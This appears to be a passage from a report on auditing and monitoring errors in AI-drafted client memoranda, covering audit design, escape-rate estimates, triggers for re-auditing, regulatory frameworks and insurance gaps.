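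An organisation with many types of work can easily choose the wrong ones to leave unchecked. Lijo simulated 200 tasks on which a model was right exactly 80% of the time. He audited ten drafts of each and called a task reliable if at least nine were correct. By luck, more than a third of the tasks qualified, and in those same audits the model appeared to be right 93% of the time on them. To avoid this mistake, the organisation should use one set of audits to choose which tasks to leave unchecked and another to measure their error rates.

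The firm should keep auditing a random sample even after it drops a routine review. Otherwise it would learn about a new fault only from a client.

### What the risk assessment should record

The assessment needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation and see which numbers are weak. For the invented firm, the main entries would be:

| Figure | Estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
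| Escape rate with AI | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.3% | Blind audit of 600 memoranda, corrected for errors the auditors missed |
| Escape rate without AI | 1.25% | 0.6% to 2.7% | The same audit, 600 unaided memoranda |
| Excess escape rate | 1.25 points | −0.5 to +3.0 points | The difference between the two |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 75% | 66% to 82% | 100 seeded errors in the normal queue |
| Mean severity | $1,680 | $930 to $3,180 | Judgement about the share of large claims |
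| Saving per memorandum | $50 | Not yet estimated | Timesheets |

Each entry also needs a date. The range for severity comes from trying different assumptions, so the firm should not present it as a 95% interval like those for the rates. If the firm borrows a rate from published research, it should record the type of work and the AI model the rate came from, since neither is likely to match its own.

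The firm should also describe exactly what it tested. That includes the version of the model, the instructions and templates, the sources that the tool could search, and how long reviewers spent on each draft. A change in any of these can alter the escape rate, so the assessment should state in advance which events will trigger a new audit:

- The supplier replaces the model, or the firm changes its instructions or templates.
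- Staff start using the tool for a new kind of work.
- Volume rises faster than the number of reviewers.
- The weekly sample or a client's complaint reveals a repeated fault.

A full audit after every model update would be impractical. If auditors find 80% of errors, the firm would need about 1,100 memoranda from each version to show that the escape rate had doubled from 2.5% to 5%. A change in the drafts is easier to detect because errors are more common there. The firm could run both versions on the same old jobs and audit the drafts before anyone reviews them. About 250 drafts from each version would be enough to detect a doubling of the draft error rate from 10% to 20%.

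This quick test can't show whether the new model's errors are harder for reviewers to notice. Even if the test finds fewer errors, the firm still needs to audit released work before it reduces checking.

A rise in volume can greatly increase the number of escaped errors even if the AI model stays the same. According to Naito, the number of documents multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose the invented firm's volume rises by 30%, to 26,000 memoranda, and it hires nobody. Review time falls from about seven minutes each to just over five. In Lijo's model, the escape rate then rises from 2.5% to 3.4%, and the number of escaped errors rises from 500 to nearly 900, an increase of almost 80%.

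If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. He has not calibrated his model with data from real institutions.

### What regulators ask for

The main official frameworks ask organisations to monitor AI and track its errors, but leave much of the choice of measure to them. In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) remains current while NIST, the federal standards agency, prepares a revision. Its playbook suggests that organisations set up ways of "detecting, tracking and measuring known risks, errors, incidents or negative impacts", and adds that what to measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The playbook's *Manage* section describes formally weighing an AI system's risks against its benefits as standard practice when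 deciding whether to deploy it.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance that would help organisations express technology risks, including those from AI, in financial terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. The draft is open for comment until 7 December 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its controls cover the operation and monitoring of AI systems, according to a comparison published by NIST. Following the standard doesn't establish how many errors go unnoticed, so a client who sees a supplier's certificate should still ask for the audit results.

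The European Union's AI Act has rules for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities. The European Commission explained these rules in draft guidance in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but an AI tool that drafts ordinary client memoranda probably doesn't.

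Like hospital reports and lists of court decisions, incident reports can't provide an escape rate, even when the rules apply. An organisation that waits for a reportable incident before measuring will also miss the minor errors that might have served as a warning.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three regulators issued in April 2026, recommends that US banks compare a model's outputs with what actually happened and look for shared assumptions or data that could make several models fail together. Both checks would suit AI-drafted work, but the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

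In November 2026 one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its examiners a separate framework for these tools. It uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The framework bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can move money may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

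According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also suggests that monitoring cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and that banks reassess a use of AI after a material change. These suggestions resemble the separate limits and audit triggers described above. But the framework does not bind banks, and under its guidance to examiners, banks need not set a separate limit on AI risk.

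### What insurance changes

An insurance payout, like a refund, moves a loss from one party to another without reducing it. When the firm calculates its own costs, it should include premiums and any losses the policy doesn't cover.

A firm can't assume that its existing insurance policy covers AI errors. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. There can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so the percentage is a poor guide to the chance that a particular firm will face one.

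The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers AI-drafted work, and whether several claims from the same fault count as one. Suppose the firm pays the first $50,000 of each claim and the insurer then pays up to $2 million. If 40 clients each lose $150,000 because of one faulty template, the total is $6 million. As 40 separate claims, these losses cost the firm $2 million and the insurer $4 million, provided any annual limit on the policy is at least $4 million. If the insurer treats them as a single claim, it pays only $2 million and the firm pays the other $4 million.
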